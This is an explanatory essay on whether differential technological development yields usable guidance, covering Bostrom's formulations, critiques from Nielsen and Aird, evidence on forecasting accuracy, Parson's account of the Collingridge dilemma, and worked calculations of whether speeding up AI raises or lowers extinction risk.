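# Whether differential technological development gives usable practical guidance

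## What the principle says, and the charge that it says little

Differential technological development (DTD) is a strategy for reducing the risks of new technology by trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they address. For example, a vaccine would come before the virus that somebody might engineer, and a new form of encryption before the computers that will break the current one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002 while writing about existential risks, threats of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Other writers have since applied it especially to biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

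Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the practice, which is older than its name, to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and spread knowledge of defensive warfare among threatened cities, hoping to make aggression impractical.

Few people reject the principle outright. The more common complaint is that it has almost no content. Everyone already prefers safe technology to dangerous technology, and being told to prefer it doesn't help someone who can't tell the two apart, or can't speed up one and slow the other.

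### Leaky bans and the order of arrival

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, came to the idea through pessimism about bans. He argued that governments probably cannot stop people from developing a feasible technology that promises a lot of money, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. Stopping development is hardest when the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. Bans are also least adequate against the technologies one would most like to ban. Imperfect enforcement may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, since a few plants that go on making them do limited damage. But with self-replicating nanobots, hypothetical microscopic machines that would copy themselves in the open environment, a single breach could be terminal.

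He argued that people can still affect how fast various technologies develop and potentially the order in which they appear, though how far they can do so depends on how we define "we". Much of the later dispute is about that qualification. He defined DTD as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially technologies that reduce the hazards of others. With nanotechnology, he wanted defence systems in place before many independent powers could build offensive ones. With biotechnology, he wanted to speed up research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He counted advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a country that "we identify as responsible" makes them.

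Bostrom's list of protective technologies includes some that look odd today, such as surveillance and superintelligence, meaning a machine intellect far beyond any human one. His reasoning for superintelligence shows what an argument about order looks like. He wrote that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, so delay does not remove them. If superintelligence comes early, it can help with other threats, for instance by speeding up nanotechnology so much that an adequate defence follows soon after the first dangerous replicators. If nanotechnology comes first, it does little to make superintelligence safer, so superintelligence should come first. He allowed one main exception. If it matters that humanity reaches superintelligence by uploading, which means copying human minds into computers, then nanotechnology would be a great help and the order might flip.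 Each premise is open to dispute, but the argument is about which order of arrival makes the later technology less dangerous, which is a separate question from whether superintelligence is good or bad.

In 2019 Bostrom restated the idea as a formal principle, which the forum introduction *Differential technological development* reproduces. The instruction is now to retard "the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", above all those that raise existential risk, and to accelerate beneficial ones, above all those that reduce existential risks "posed by nature or by other technologies". Two things changed. Natural hazards came in, so a system for deflecting asteroids would qualify although no technology sends the asteroid. And "implementation" gave way to "development", which makes a practical difference, since a regulator can hold back the use of something that already exists while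 development has to slow down in the laboratory. (Bostrom had not kept strictly to "implementation" in 2002 either; the passage on biological weapons speaks of delaying their development.)

Both versions keep the broad word "beneficial", which leaves them open to the charge of emptiness because the advice to accelerate beneficial technologies follows more or less from the meaning of the word. Most of the content is in the clauses that begin with "especially".

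### "Somebody will invent it anyway"

An objection older than the charge of triviality is that steering technology is futile, because whatever is feasible will be invented sooner or later. If this were right, the principle would fail even if it weren't trivial. Bostrom called the general version of this idea the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

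Sandberg gives examples of long gaps between idea and execution. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters were built a few centuries later. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1923 about using genetic engineering to improve human health. Doctors now use gene therapies carefully, and the scientist He Jiankui has altered the human germline without state oversight. Sandberg grants that the conjecture is false if taken literally, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, and a civilisation with finite time and matter will leave even some fairly simple ones unbuilt. The version that matters is that an advanced civilisation will be able to do any significant thing technology permits if somebody in it wants to, even if only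 one person or a small group does.

If this is true, it settles which capabilities humanity ends up with, but not when they arrive, in what order, or who holds them first. Bostrom himself concluded in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a technology's effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funders can influence all of these. Sandberg adds two imagined histories. In one, vaccines or antibiotics exist before long-range sea voyages begin, and the New World escapes its great epidemics. This assumes the sailors would have shared their medicines, which they might not have done, but Sandberg's point is only that nothing forced the ships to come first. In the other, space rockets precede the discovery of radioactivity, so some people may already live off the planet by the time anyone can build a nuclear weapon.

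Some technologies can only be developed in a certain order. A telescope needs clear glass and a telegraph needs electricity, so no funding decision could have reversed those sequences. Other technologies are known to be possible long before anybody invests in them. Sandberg's example is the semaphore system for sending messages over long distances. He thinks many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, which makes their order highly contingent. If he is right, DTD could change the order in which a dangerous technology and a protective one arrive, as long as neither depends on the other.

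Bostrom also noticed that people apply the futility argument in one direction only. When a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field, scientists protest that researchers elsewhere will do the same work anyway, but nobody uses that argument against a proposal to raise funding. Self-interest is one explanation, but he gave another that does not depend on bad faith. A technology might bring a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to the world as a whole. If some other country will develop it regardless, the harm happens either way, so even a fairly altruistic government may decide that it might as well take the benefit.

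That reasoning assumes that H is the same whenever the technology arrives. But the harm might be H if the technology comes early and a smaller amount, H′, if it comes a few years later, after a vaccine or a treaty is in place. A government that brings the date forward by going ahead then has to compare B with H − H′, which may well be larger. If it is, the comparison counts against going ahead even if the completion conjecture is entirely correct. This argument applies only if the government's choice changes the date, and the conjecture doesn't help answer that factual question.

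### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Bostrom left "beneficial" as a single heap. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, a group of five with Sandberg among them and most of them at Oxford, sorted it in a 2022 paper that takes the idea to readers in research policy. They begin with risk-increasing technologies, which either do insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. Against these they set three kinds of protective technology:

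- A safety technology reduces the harm from a risky technology by modifying it. Carbon capture, which cuts the emissions of a power plant that goes on burning fossil fuel, is Sandberg's example.
- A defensive technology reduces the harm and leaves the risky technology as it was. Sandberg's examples are seat belts and airbags.
- A substitute technology gives similar benefits at lower risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuel.

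The border between safety and defence is a little blurry. It isn't obvious why a chimney filter counts as modifying a power plant when an airbag doesn't count as modifying a car. A vaccine is a clearer case of defence, since it changes the patient rather than the virus. The distinction is still useful because each kind of technology depends on different people. Whoever runs the risky technology has to install the safety technology, while people exposed to the danger can often adopt a defence themselves. For a substitute to be adopted, customers have to choose it.

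The same group also tightened the definition, which no longer includes the word "beneficial". In their wording, which Sandberg repeats, DTD means to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". A better battery for a hearing aid is beneficial, but under this definition it is irrelevant to DTD unless it changes how dangerous some other technology is.

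### Is it too obvious to be useful?

A commenter called Pattern gave a friendly version of the charge that DTD is trivial, replying to an online post by the researcher Michael Aird that it was "an idea that seems as good and obvious as utilitarianism". Aird partly agreed, but warned that many things look obvious only after someone has put them into words. He also thought it apparent that most people who make decisions about technology, including funders, universities, scientists and politicians, do not think in these terms.

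Aird's example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new and possibly more dangerous properties in order to study it. He said the debate over its risks is almost entirely about whether the research is net beneficial, even slightly, and hardly anyone asks whether the same effort could go into something that reduces the danger. He quoted a similar remark by the podcast host Rob Wiblin: if you really can't tell whether a project is good or bad for the world, why not find one that you are confident is good? Wiblin immediately raised the counterexample of a project with a 55 per cent chance of doing enormous good, but did not pursue it.

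Aird's reply is a decent answer to the charge that the principle is obvious, but a weaker answer to the charge that it is useless. It rests on his impression that decision-makers don't think this way. If he is right, they may never have considered the order of technologies, in which case pointing it out helps them, or they may have considered it and found no way to apply it. Some policy groups have considered it by now. In *Preparing for Launch*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that the sequence in which AI capabilities arrive matters. They again use the broad word "beneficial" when they say that the United States should accelerate "both beneficial and defensive technologies".

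Pattern's comment also raised a difficulty. Suppose technology A is dangerous, and technology B, which removes the danger, can only be built on top of A. Slowing development looks wise before A exists, but afterwards it delays B. Aird accepted this and thought the framework could accommodate it by counting A as less harmful than it looks, or even as protective on balance, because it leads to B. He conceded that nothing in Bostrom's original formulation would prompt anyone to do so. The idea is at least less obvious than it first appeared, since it calls for opposite policies before and after A exists.

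Another defence is that DTD means something different from doing good. In a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, Aird gave two examples. Handing out bednets against malaria saves children's lives, and is plausibly good whether or not it affects catastrophic risk. Slowing a technology that is very slightly risky but would make a great many living people better off would fit the principle and might still be a mistake. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that the principle is true by definition. It also means that the principle cannot settle any decision on its own, since somebody still has to weigh the reduction in risk against everything else.

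Sandbrink and his co-authors appear to have moved towards that view as they revised their paper. The 2022 draft, *Differential technology development*, has "a responsible innovation principle" in its subtitle. Responsible innovation is the field that studies how to steer research towards socially good ends. By December 2023 they had changed "principle" to "consideration" and described the approach as "one lens" for generating policy options, which would then be assessed more fully. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), replaced the name "differential technology development" with "risk-sensitive innovation".

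It is easy to read too much into this. The authors considered their audience from the start. Before settling on a name in 2022, they had considered "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress", and they chose the name they thought would best fit the responsible-innovation literature. Not every revision softened the message, either, since "delay" in the first abstract became "delay or halt" in the later ones. Still, a principle gives people a reason to choose one option over another, whereas a lens gives them more options and leaves them needing some other way to choose. Critics who find the principle empty could therefore accept the lens and keep most of their objection. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts even that the category is defined well enough to be useful.

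### Three tests of usable guidance

Settling the matter takes some standard of what usable guidance is. The yardstick adopted here is not one that Bostrom or his critics proposed. A principle guides an actor in a particular decision if it passes three tests:

1. It leads the actor to do something that he or she would not have done anyway.
2. The actor can know the relevant facts when the decision has to be made.
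3. The actor has the power to speed up or slow down the technologies in question.

Sandbrink and colleagues themselves set conditions close to these requirements of knowledge and power. They wrote that DTD is of practical use only to people who can anticipate or identify a technology's impacts and can intervene in its timing, and they found both "sometimes viable". DTD's usefulness therefore depends on how often they are viable, and for which of the government funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies that the paper addresses.

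The charge of triviality concerns the requirement that the principle make a difference. A foundation that pays for vaccine research because vaccines save lives learns nothing from hearing that vaccines are protective. But if it has to choose between two vaccines of equal value to ordinary public health, and only one would also work against a whole class of pathogens that someone might engineer, DTD gives it a new reason to prefer that one.

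Critics have a practical objection for each test. They say the effects of research are too hard to foresee for anyone to sort technologies reliably when they have to choose. They say one funder, laboratory or even country can barely change the order in which worldwide research delivers its results. And they say slowing anything is so difficult that the only advice left is "accelerate the good", which most funders believed they were already doing.

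Defenders have partly conceded the last of these. Aird tentatively suggested that advancing protective work is often preferable to holding back risky work, partly because people like new technology and research funding and will fight attempts to restrict them. Sandberg also thinks that speeding up protective work deserves more investigation than it has had, because bans have held poorly.

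## Predicting whether a line of research will raise or lower risk

Even speeding up protective work, which the principle's defenders find its more practical half, requires knowing in advance which work is protective. A funder has to judge whether a technology will, on balance, lower or raise risk, often when it is still only a proposal in a grant application.

Nielsen argues that predicting whether a line of research will raise or lower risk is much harder than it looks. People tend to shorten the principle to "prefer defence to offence", but equally well-informed people can sort the same technologies in opposite ways.

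### Confident disagreement

One of his examples is the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s, nicknamed "Star Wars". At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other because each could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Although the shield was designed to stop incoming missiles, many analysts argued that a country behind it would have less retaliation to fear and so would be more likely to strike first. The shield might also provoke the Soviet Union into doing something rash. Whether it would raise or lower risk therefore depended on how the two governments would react, which no amount of technical knowledge about the interceptors could settle.

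Another example is the brain-computer interface, a device that connects a person's brain directly to a machine. Nielsen has heard people call it obviously protective, because it might strengthen human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with future superintelligent machines. But it might also let companies or governments influence or even dominate its users. When he raises such cases, many people deny any ambiguity, yet they disagree about whether the technology is defensive or offensive.

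This impression comes from conversations, not a survey. If it is right, it is bad for funders. Advisers who are unsure at least warn a funder to be careful. When advisers are all certain but disagree, a funder who consults only one of them will get a clear answer and won't notice the disagreement.

Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies is some of Nielsen's best evidence, since it includes both superintelligence and surveillance. Bostrom thought surveillance would make necessary regulation easier to enforce. Nielsen expects that more surveillance will by default increase risk, and many people see it as a tool of tyranny. He also points out that superintelligence, which was supposed to help the world survive nanotechnology, would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as DTD, and wonders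 whether the label depends on which danger people are worrying about in public, which was more often nanotechnology in 2002 and is more often AI now. He still finds it at least plausible that superintelligence will turn out to be essential for protection. A calculation may not settle such a dispute either. When Nick Beckstead modelled faster AI progress in *Differential technological development*, whether it helped or harmed depended on quantities that are very hard to estimate.

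Forecasters have quantified some disagreements of this kind. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports on a tournament that brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. The superforecasters expected nuclear weapons to spread further than the experts did, yet they thought nuclear conflict less likely. So the two groups would probably disagree about the value of a technology that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, even if they agreed that it would work. The sample of experts was small for the shorter-term questions. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about nuclear risk.

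Nielsen thinks it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology raises or lowers risk. He gives flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as examples that plainly lower it. But Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" to help people think about the long-run effects of investing in new technologies, and Nielsen finds that whether these will raise or lower risk is often a very complicated question. He admits he is tempted to give up on long-range foresight and respond only to imminent problems.

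His examples don't quite justify going that far. In most of them, whether the technology raises or lowers risk depends on who holds it, when they get it and how others respond. A missile shield held by one superpower in 1985 is therefore easier to assess than missile shields in general, but predicting the effect of a technology on risk often requires predicting politics.

### Where research money ends up

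A more basic worry is that funders can't foresee even which subject a piece of research will contribute to, let alone its effect on risk. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, tested this on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of research. Its 27 institutes and centres mostly cover particular diseases or parts of the body, and each has its own budget. But about 180 committees, each covering a scientific topic such as cell signalling, score the applications. Each institute must then fund its applications in order of rank until its money runs out.

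Money tends to go to fields that are already promising, so simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded fields would exaggerate its effect. The economists therefore looked at applications within 25 places of an institute's cut-off, where success is close to luck. If more than half of a research area's borderline applications won funding, they treated the extra money as a windfall. They then traced grants to the resulting publications, and from there to company patents that cited those publications or closely similar ones.

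An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 additional private-sector patents. In separate estimates, the same sum produced about 1.4 patents in the funded disease area and 2.2 in others. These two figures add up to more than 2.7 and have wide margins of error, so the exact split is doubtful. The economists report that "fully half" of the patents were for diseases other than the one funded.

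This is good evidence that research gets used outside the area it was funded for, but it is much weaker evidence about risk. If money for cancer research leads to a heart drug, the benefit goes to different patients but is still a benefit. The study counted patents and did not measure harm, so it would have counted a patented technique as a success even if the technique also made viruses easier to engineer. A use outside the disease funded could also have been predictable. The economists give the example of a cancer institute that pays for a study of cell division in frog embryos, which might also help people who work on ageing and tissue regeneration, and a biologist could probably have predicted those uses.

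One of their side findings bears more directly on foresight. Their estimates hardly changed when they added controls for how promising each research area was. They suggest this may be because the NIH cannot tell at the time of funding which areas will prove more productive.

Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-category spillovers in medical research*, found that scientists' publications depart from the topics of their grants to a similar degree. The NIH labels its grants with categories for diseases, conditions and research fields. The team trained a machine-learning model to apply the same labels to more than 1.2 million publications from over 90,000 grants awarded between 2008 and 2016. In the later version, *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), 70 per cent of publications had at least one category that their grant lacked. The share was 58 per cent after the team merged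 categories so similar that crossing between them means little.

Clinical and disease-oriented research strayed from its original subject less often than other work. Grants that answered an NIH call on a particular topic strayed slightly more. A funder seeking protective research can therefore probably be more confident about a vaccine trial than about basic virology, but writing a narrower call for proposals may not help. These NIH studies measured only changes of subject. Neither measured the kind of spillover that worries people most, in which work meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable and so could raise risk instead of lowering it.

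### How well old forecasts have held up

Technology forecasters have done better than their reputation, at least by some measures. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment that would exist by 2020. The sources ranged from a think-tank report to a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists each scored only the predictions in fields they knew, from 0 for wrong to 1 for entirely right, and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

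A prediction counted as entirely right if, by 2020, somebody in a technologically developed country had built and tested the predicted system, was selling it, or had put it into use, even experimentally. One prediction was that swarms of armed drones could destroy many ground targets. Whoever made it knew something useful about feasibility, but did not need to know how drone swarms would affect risk. Somebody applying DTD does need to know that, including whether the swarms would make wars more likely or help an invader more than a defender.

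Kott and Perconti also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which matter most for catastrophic risk. They didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, so missing a terrible weapon would not have lowered a forecaster's score. They acknowledge this omission as a serious limitation.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found much lower success rates. Kott and Perconti report them as 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14 per cent for longer ones. A large part of the difference probably comes from how the forecasts were scored. Fye's team allowed an error of 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a 20-year forecast had to be right to within six years. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as successful if the technology was ready by 2020.

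The stricter test is the relevant one for DTD, which is about the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose experts expect both a danger and its remedy in about 20 years, and either estimate could easily be off by more than six years. They may be right that both will arrive, but they can't say which will come first.

Technological progress is easier to predict in some fields than in others. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. According to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, eight experts rated the predictions on a five-point scale. Fewer than half had come true by the end of the century, but in computing and communications about 80 per cent had. Albright attributed the higher rate to steady improvements and falling prices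 in computers and communications equipment that were already under way in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, came closest to asking whether research will raise or lower risk, because he separated predictions about technology from predictions about its effects. He compared what Americans had predicted over those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than those about technical change. Specialists in a field did no better than anyone else. This is only indirect evidence, because "effects" covers far more than risk and forecasting methods have changed since 1940. Sandberg has an anecdote that fits the finding about effects. The writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun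 would make war more terrible. Maxim understood the gun perfectly well, but he answered that it would make war impossible.

People can forecast some variables that matter for catastrophe. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not at predicting border changes. Such forecasts are usually scored by AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports AUCs of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on 25-year proliferation forecasts.

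These scores are impressive, but nuclear proliferation is slow and rare, and a forecaster can score well by ranking the few countries with known nuclear ambitions above the many without any. The researchers' best guess is that the scores reflect both fairly easy questions and unusually good forecasters. The forecasters were also predicting who would acquire a weapon that had existed for more than forty years, which is a different task from judging whether something nobody has built yet will raise or lower risk.

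These numbers warrant caution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched the historical record for lessons a grantmaker could use and found few there. Old forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and there is usually no simple baseline, such as extending a trend, to compare their forecasts with. Many of the forecasts are also too vague to score. A 1964 prediction that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, for example, could mean a universal vaccine or merely that many people would get the existing ones. The track record therefore can't show that it is impossible to predict whether a technology will raise or lower risk, but it gives no reason for confidence either, since it mostly concerns whether things would be built.

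### The Collingridge dilemma and Parson's reply

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why waiting until a technology's effects are visible doesn't solve the problem of uncertain foresight. Early on, a technology is still changing and few people use it, so nobody knows enough about its harms to control them well. By the time the harms are plain, companies have invested in the technology and users depend on it, so both will resist control. In its strongest form, this Collingridge dilemma implies that a society can never manage a technological risk properly.

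The law professor Edward Parson thinks history refutes the stark version. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), he agrees that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread, but argues that its severity varies widely from case to case. He describes three kinds of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that have been more difficult and contentious, though he warns that the categories overlap.

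| Kind of risk | Example | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Managed fairly well* | | | |
| New technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Known pollutants from burning fuel | Good | Late, but it catches up |
| Precaution built into the system | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Limited, since failures are rare and complex | Strong, with few operators and many safeguards |
| Risk from the research itself | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Very weak | Strong, through public funders and a small community |
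| *Harder to manage* | | | |
| Newly discovered mechanism of harm | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and the ozone layer | Arrives late | Gradual, since an established industry resists at first |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, climate engineering | Weak | Has to govern behaviour as well as devices |
| Loosely defined technology | Nanotechnology, artificial intelligence | Weak, since one name covers many things | Rules easily miss their target |

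Familiar mechanisms are encouraging for DTD because people can judge a technology's risk without understanding everything about it. As Parson puts it, "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". A factory process may be entirely new, but it emits substances whose behaviour chemists already understand.

Parson's other examples of success are less helpful, because in those cases people controlled risks they understood poorly. Nuclear engineers could not calculate every way a reactor might fail, so they added several layers of protection. Scientists paused early genetic engineering experiments while they assessed the danger, then went ahead with tighter laboratory rules. Parson concedes that this second success might have been good management or luck. Either way, these cases show that society can sometimes cope without good foresight, which is reassuring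 for regulators but doesn't help someone who has to decide now which of two technologies to speed up.

CFCs show that a confident judgement about whether a technology will raise or lower risk can be wrong. Manufacturers adopted them around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, so a funder at the time could reasonably have classed them as a substitute technology. Chemists discovered the threat to the ozone layer only in the 1970s. People had judged the known mechanisms correctly, but the harm came through one that nobody had thought of.

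Another difficulty for DTD is that several of the technologies its supporters care about most, including synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI, are on Parson's list of loosely defined ones. Part of the remedy is to ask about more specific technologies. Experts can make some progress on whether a better way of screening orders for synthetic DNA lowers risk, but they can hardly answer the same question about synthetic biology as a whole.

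### When foresight tends to work

Sandberg tries to identify when people can predict whether a technology will raise or lower risk, and do so well enough to act. He thinks this prediction is generally easier in any of three situations.

A technology's risk may follow from one of its defining features. Physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones long before anybody built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Or a technology may improve in small steps, so that people can extrapolate from earlier versions. Sandberg says that large language models will very foreseeably enable new kinds of scams and disinformation, since they scale up abilities that software already had. Albright's result for computing also fits this pattern of gradual improvement well. Finally, a technology may spread slowly or unevenly, as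 cars did, which lets people observe its effects and develop protection before everybody has it.

His example of failure is the work of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who studied surfaces that do not reflect radar while working in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors saw no reason to stop its publication. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. The censors' job was to spot research with military value, and they missed this in the middle of the Cold War. They only had to notice that the work mattered, which is easier than judging whether it would raise or lower risk. It is still debatable whether stealth aircraft have made the world safer or more dangerous.

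The success is post-quantum encryption, meaning codes that a quantum computer could not break. According to Sandberg, a fully developed quantum computer will be able to crack nearly all the encryption now in use, and the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to have replacements in place before then. The danger follows from a defining feature of the machine and the new codes address it directly, so nobody has to predict how rival governments will react. So far only the prediction has succeeded, because the protection depends on whether people install the codes in time.

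Sandberg's conditions help more with identifying a particular harm than with judging whether research raises or lowers risk overall. Gain-of-function research meets the first condition, since making a pathogen spread more easily carries an obvious risk of accidents and misuse, but scientists still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh that risk.

Sandberg's partial answer is that people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad but disagree less about what would make it safer. Opponents and supporters of gain-of-function research can both support a vaccine that works against the whole class of viruses under study. This advantage of concentrating on protective technology narrows Nielsen's objection considerably but doesn't remove it, because the missile shield was also supposed to make people safer. Sandberg therefore adds that the protective technology should act mainly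 through direct effects, and that judgement is less reliable where there are knock-on effects or a technology has many general uses.

### Deciding whether a judgement is good enough

Nobody will be certain in advance whether a line of research will raise or lower risk, so a funder or official has to decide how confident they need to be to act. They could use the following procedure, which combines advice from Nielsen, Parson and Sandberg with simple arithmetic.

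1. Name one specific capability, the danger it affects, and the steps by which it would affect it. If nobody can write the steps down, there isn't yet a judgement to act on.
2. Ask how people might want to use the capability, which is Parson's question, and how anyone who felt threatened by it would respond. If a plausible answer reverses the sign, the judgement holds only for certain owners or a certain period, and the funder should say which.
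3. Ask several people for a probability that the work will reduce risk, before they have talked to each other. At least one of them should be inclined to expect the opposite. If they are far apart, the funder should count the sign as unsettled, however sure each of them is.
4. Compare that probability with what is at stake, as set out below.
5. Choose a date for looking again, and prefer commitments that can be stopped. Nielsen wants regular re-evaluation, and Parson wants controls that authorities can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

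Let *p* be the probability that the work reduces risk, *G* the gain if it does, and *L* the loss if it raises risk instead. Going ahead is better than doing nothing when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, *p* has to exceed 50 per cent, so Wiblin's project with a 55 per cent chance of doing good would pass. If the loss is four times the gain, *p* has to exceed 80 per cent. A project that passes is better than doing nothing, but a funder with a limited budget should still prefer a surer project if its expected gain is higher.

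A moderately confident judgement is enough to justify work on post-quantum encryption, because a mistake would mainly waste effort and perhaps produce some flawed software. The possible loss from Reagan's missile shield, *L*, included a nuclear war, so an official who was 90 per cent sure that the shield was defensive could still have been wrong to build it.

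## Estimating the net effect of a speed-up: worked examples

A funder may judge every effect of a technology correctly and still not know whether it should come sooner. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but it could also protect people from engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Developing it sooner leaves less time to make it safe but brings that protection earlier. Comparing these two effects requires numerical estimates, which several people have tried to make.

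### Beckstead's model of faster AI progress

Nick Beckstead published his model in 2015, while working for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He took his figures from a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, organised by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, with 5 percentage points from advanced AI and 14 from everything else.

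In *Differential technological development*, Beckstead spread those 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.165 points a year. He also assumed that the other risks would become negligible once somebody had developed advanced AI safely. So AI arriving a year sooner removes about 0.165 points of other risk.

Speeding up AI by a year also means losing a year of preparation. Beckstead couldn't think of a simple and reasonable way to model the value of that year, so he left readers to supply their own figure and gave an example. Suppose 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 points to 2.5. Each year of research then reduces the risk by 0.125 points on average, which is less than the 0.165 points gained by speeding up, so speeding up AI makes extinction less likely. But if 10 years of research would be enough to halve the risk, each lost year adds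 0.25 points, and speeding up AI makes extinction more likely.

The break-even point is about 15 years (2.5 divided by 0.165). More generally, if the risk from AI is *A* and the other risks total *B*, spread over *T* years, speeding up AI is safer only if halving its risk would take more than *AT*/(2*B*) years. Nobody in 2015 could have said with confidence whether halving the risk would take 12 years or 18.

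Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, replied in the comments that he thought AI was about ten times as risky as everything else combined, so under the model, speeding it up would still increase the overall risk. With his ratio, speeding up would be safer only if preparation took more than 425 years to halve the risk. He added that less general AI might help small groups do more damage. He also argued that people who care far more about reducing suffering than about creating happiness should oppose a speed-up even if it made extinction less likely. He reasoned that advanced AI would probably colonise space, which might spread suffering, whereas the other routes to extinction would leave space uncolonised.

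Beckstead listed eight limitations, some of which could reverse the result. Other risks are unlikely to be spread evenly over the century. If AI would arrive in 2050 and a dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward by a year would not reduce anyone's exposure to the nanotechnology. AI might also leave some dangers in place, such as nuclear weapons. A year of preparation may be more useful when AI is nearly finished and researchers understand what they are preparing for, or less useful if the easy work is already done. He had little confidence in the survey's estimates and guessed that its respondents were unusually worried about catastrophe. The model also does not account for which country gets advanced AI first or whether the world is peaceful at the time.

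### The same calculation with newer estimates

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) cites more recent figures for the risk from AI, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues reported in 2025. Those surveys cover only AI, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that the other risks add up to about a 1 in 15 chance of extinction by 2100. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, converts Ord's estimate to about 0.08 percentage points a year.

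| Estimates used | Gain per year of speed-up | Cost if 20 years would halve AI risk | Cost if 10 years would halve it | Break-even halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, AI risk 5% | 0.165 points | 0.125 points | 0.25 points | about 15 years |
| Newer estimates, AI risk 5% | 0.08 points | 0.125 points | 0.25 points | about 31 years |
| Newer estimates, AI risk 10% | 0.08 points | 0.25 points | 0.5 points | about 63 years |

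Beckstead's 20-year example now counts against speeding up AI. In the middle row the AI risk is the same as in 2008, and the answer changes only because Ord rated the other dangers lower. The calculation is rough because it combines a survey with one philosopher's judgement, and the AI figures may include outcomes short of extinction.

It is still hard to estimate how quickly preparation reduces the risk, which is the subject of Gan's paper. Gan starts with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if this happens at full speed and about 40 per cent under strict safety regulation. Gan represents the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. For the pause to reduce the risk that much, safety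 research must cut all later danger by 8.3 per cent a month, halving it in about eight months.

That rate follows from the group's two guesses. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Beckstead's 20 years is thirty times as long as Gan's eight months, though Gan is describing a later period, when researchers would have far more computing power and could study the dangerous systems directly. Still, both figures are below the 31-year break-even point, so someone who accepts the newer risk estimates can reject a general speed-up of AI without knowing which figure is more accurate.

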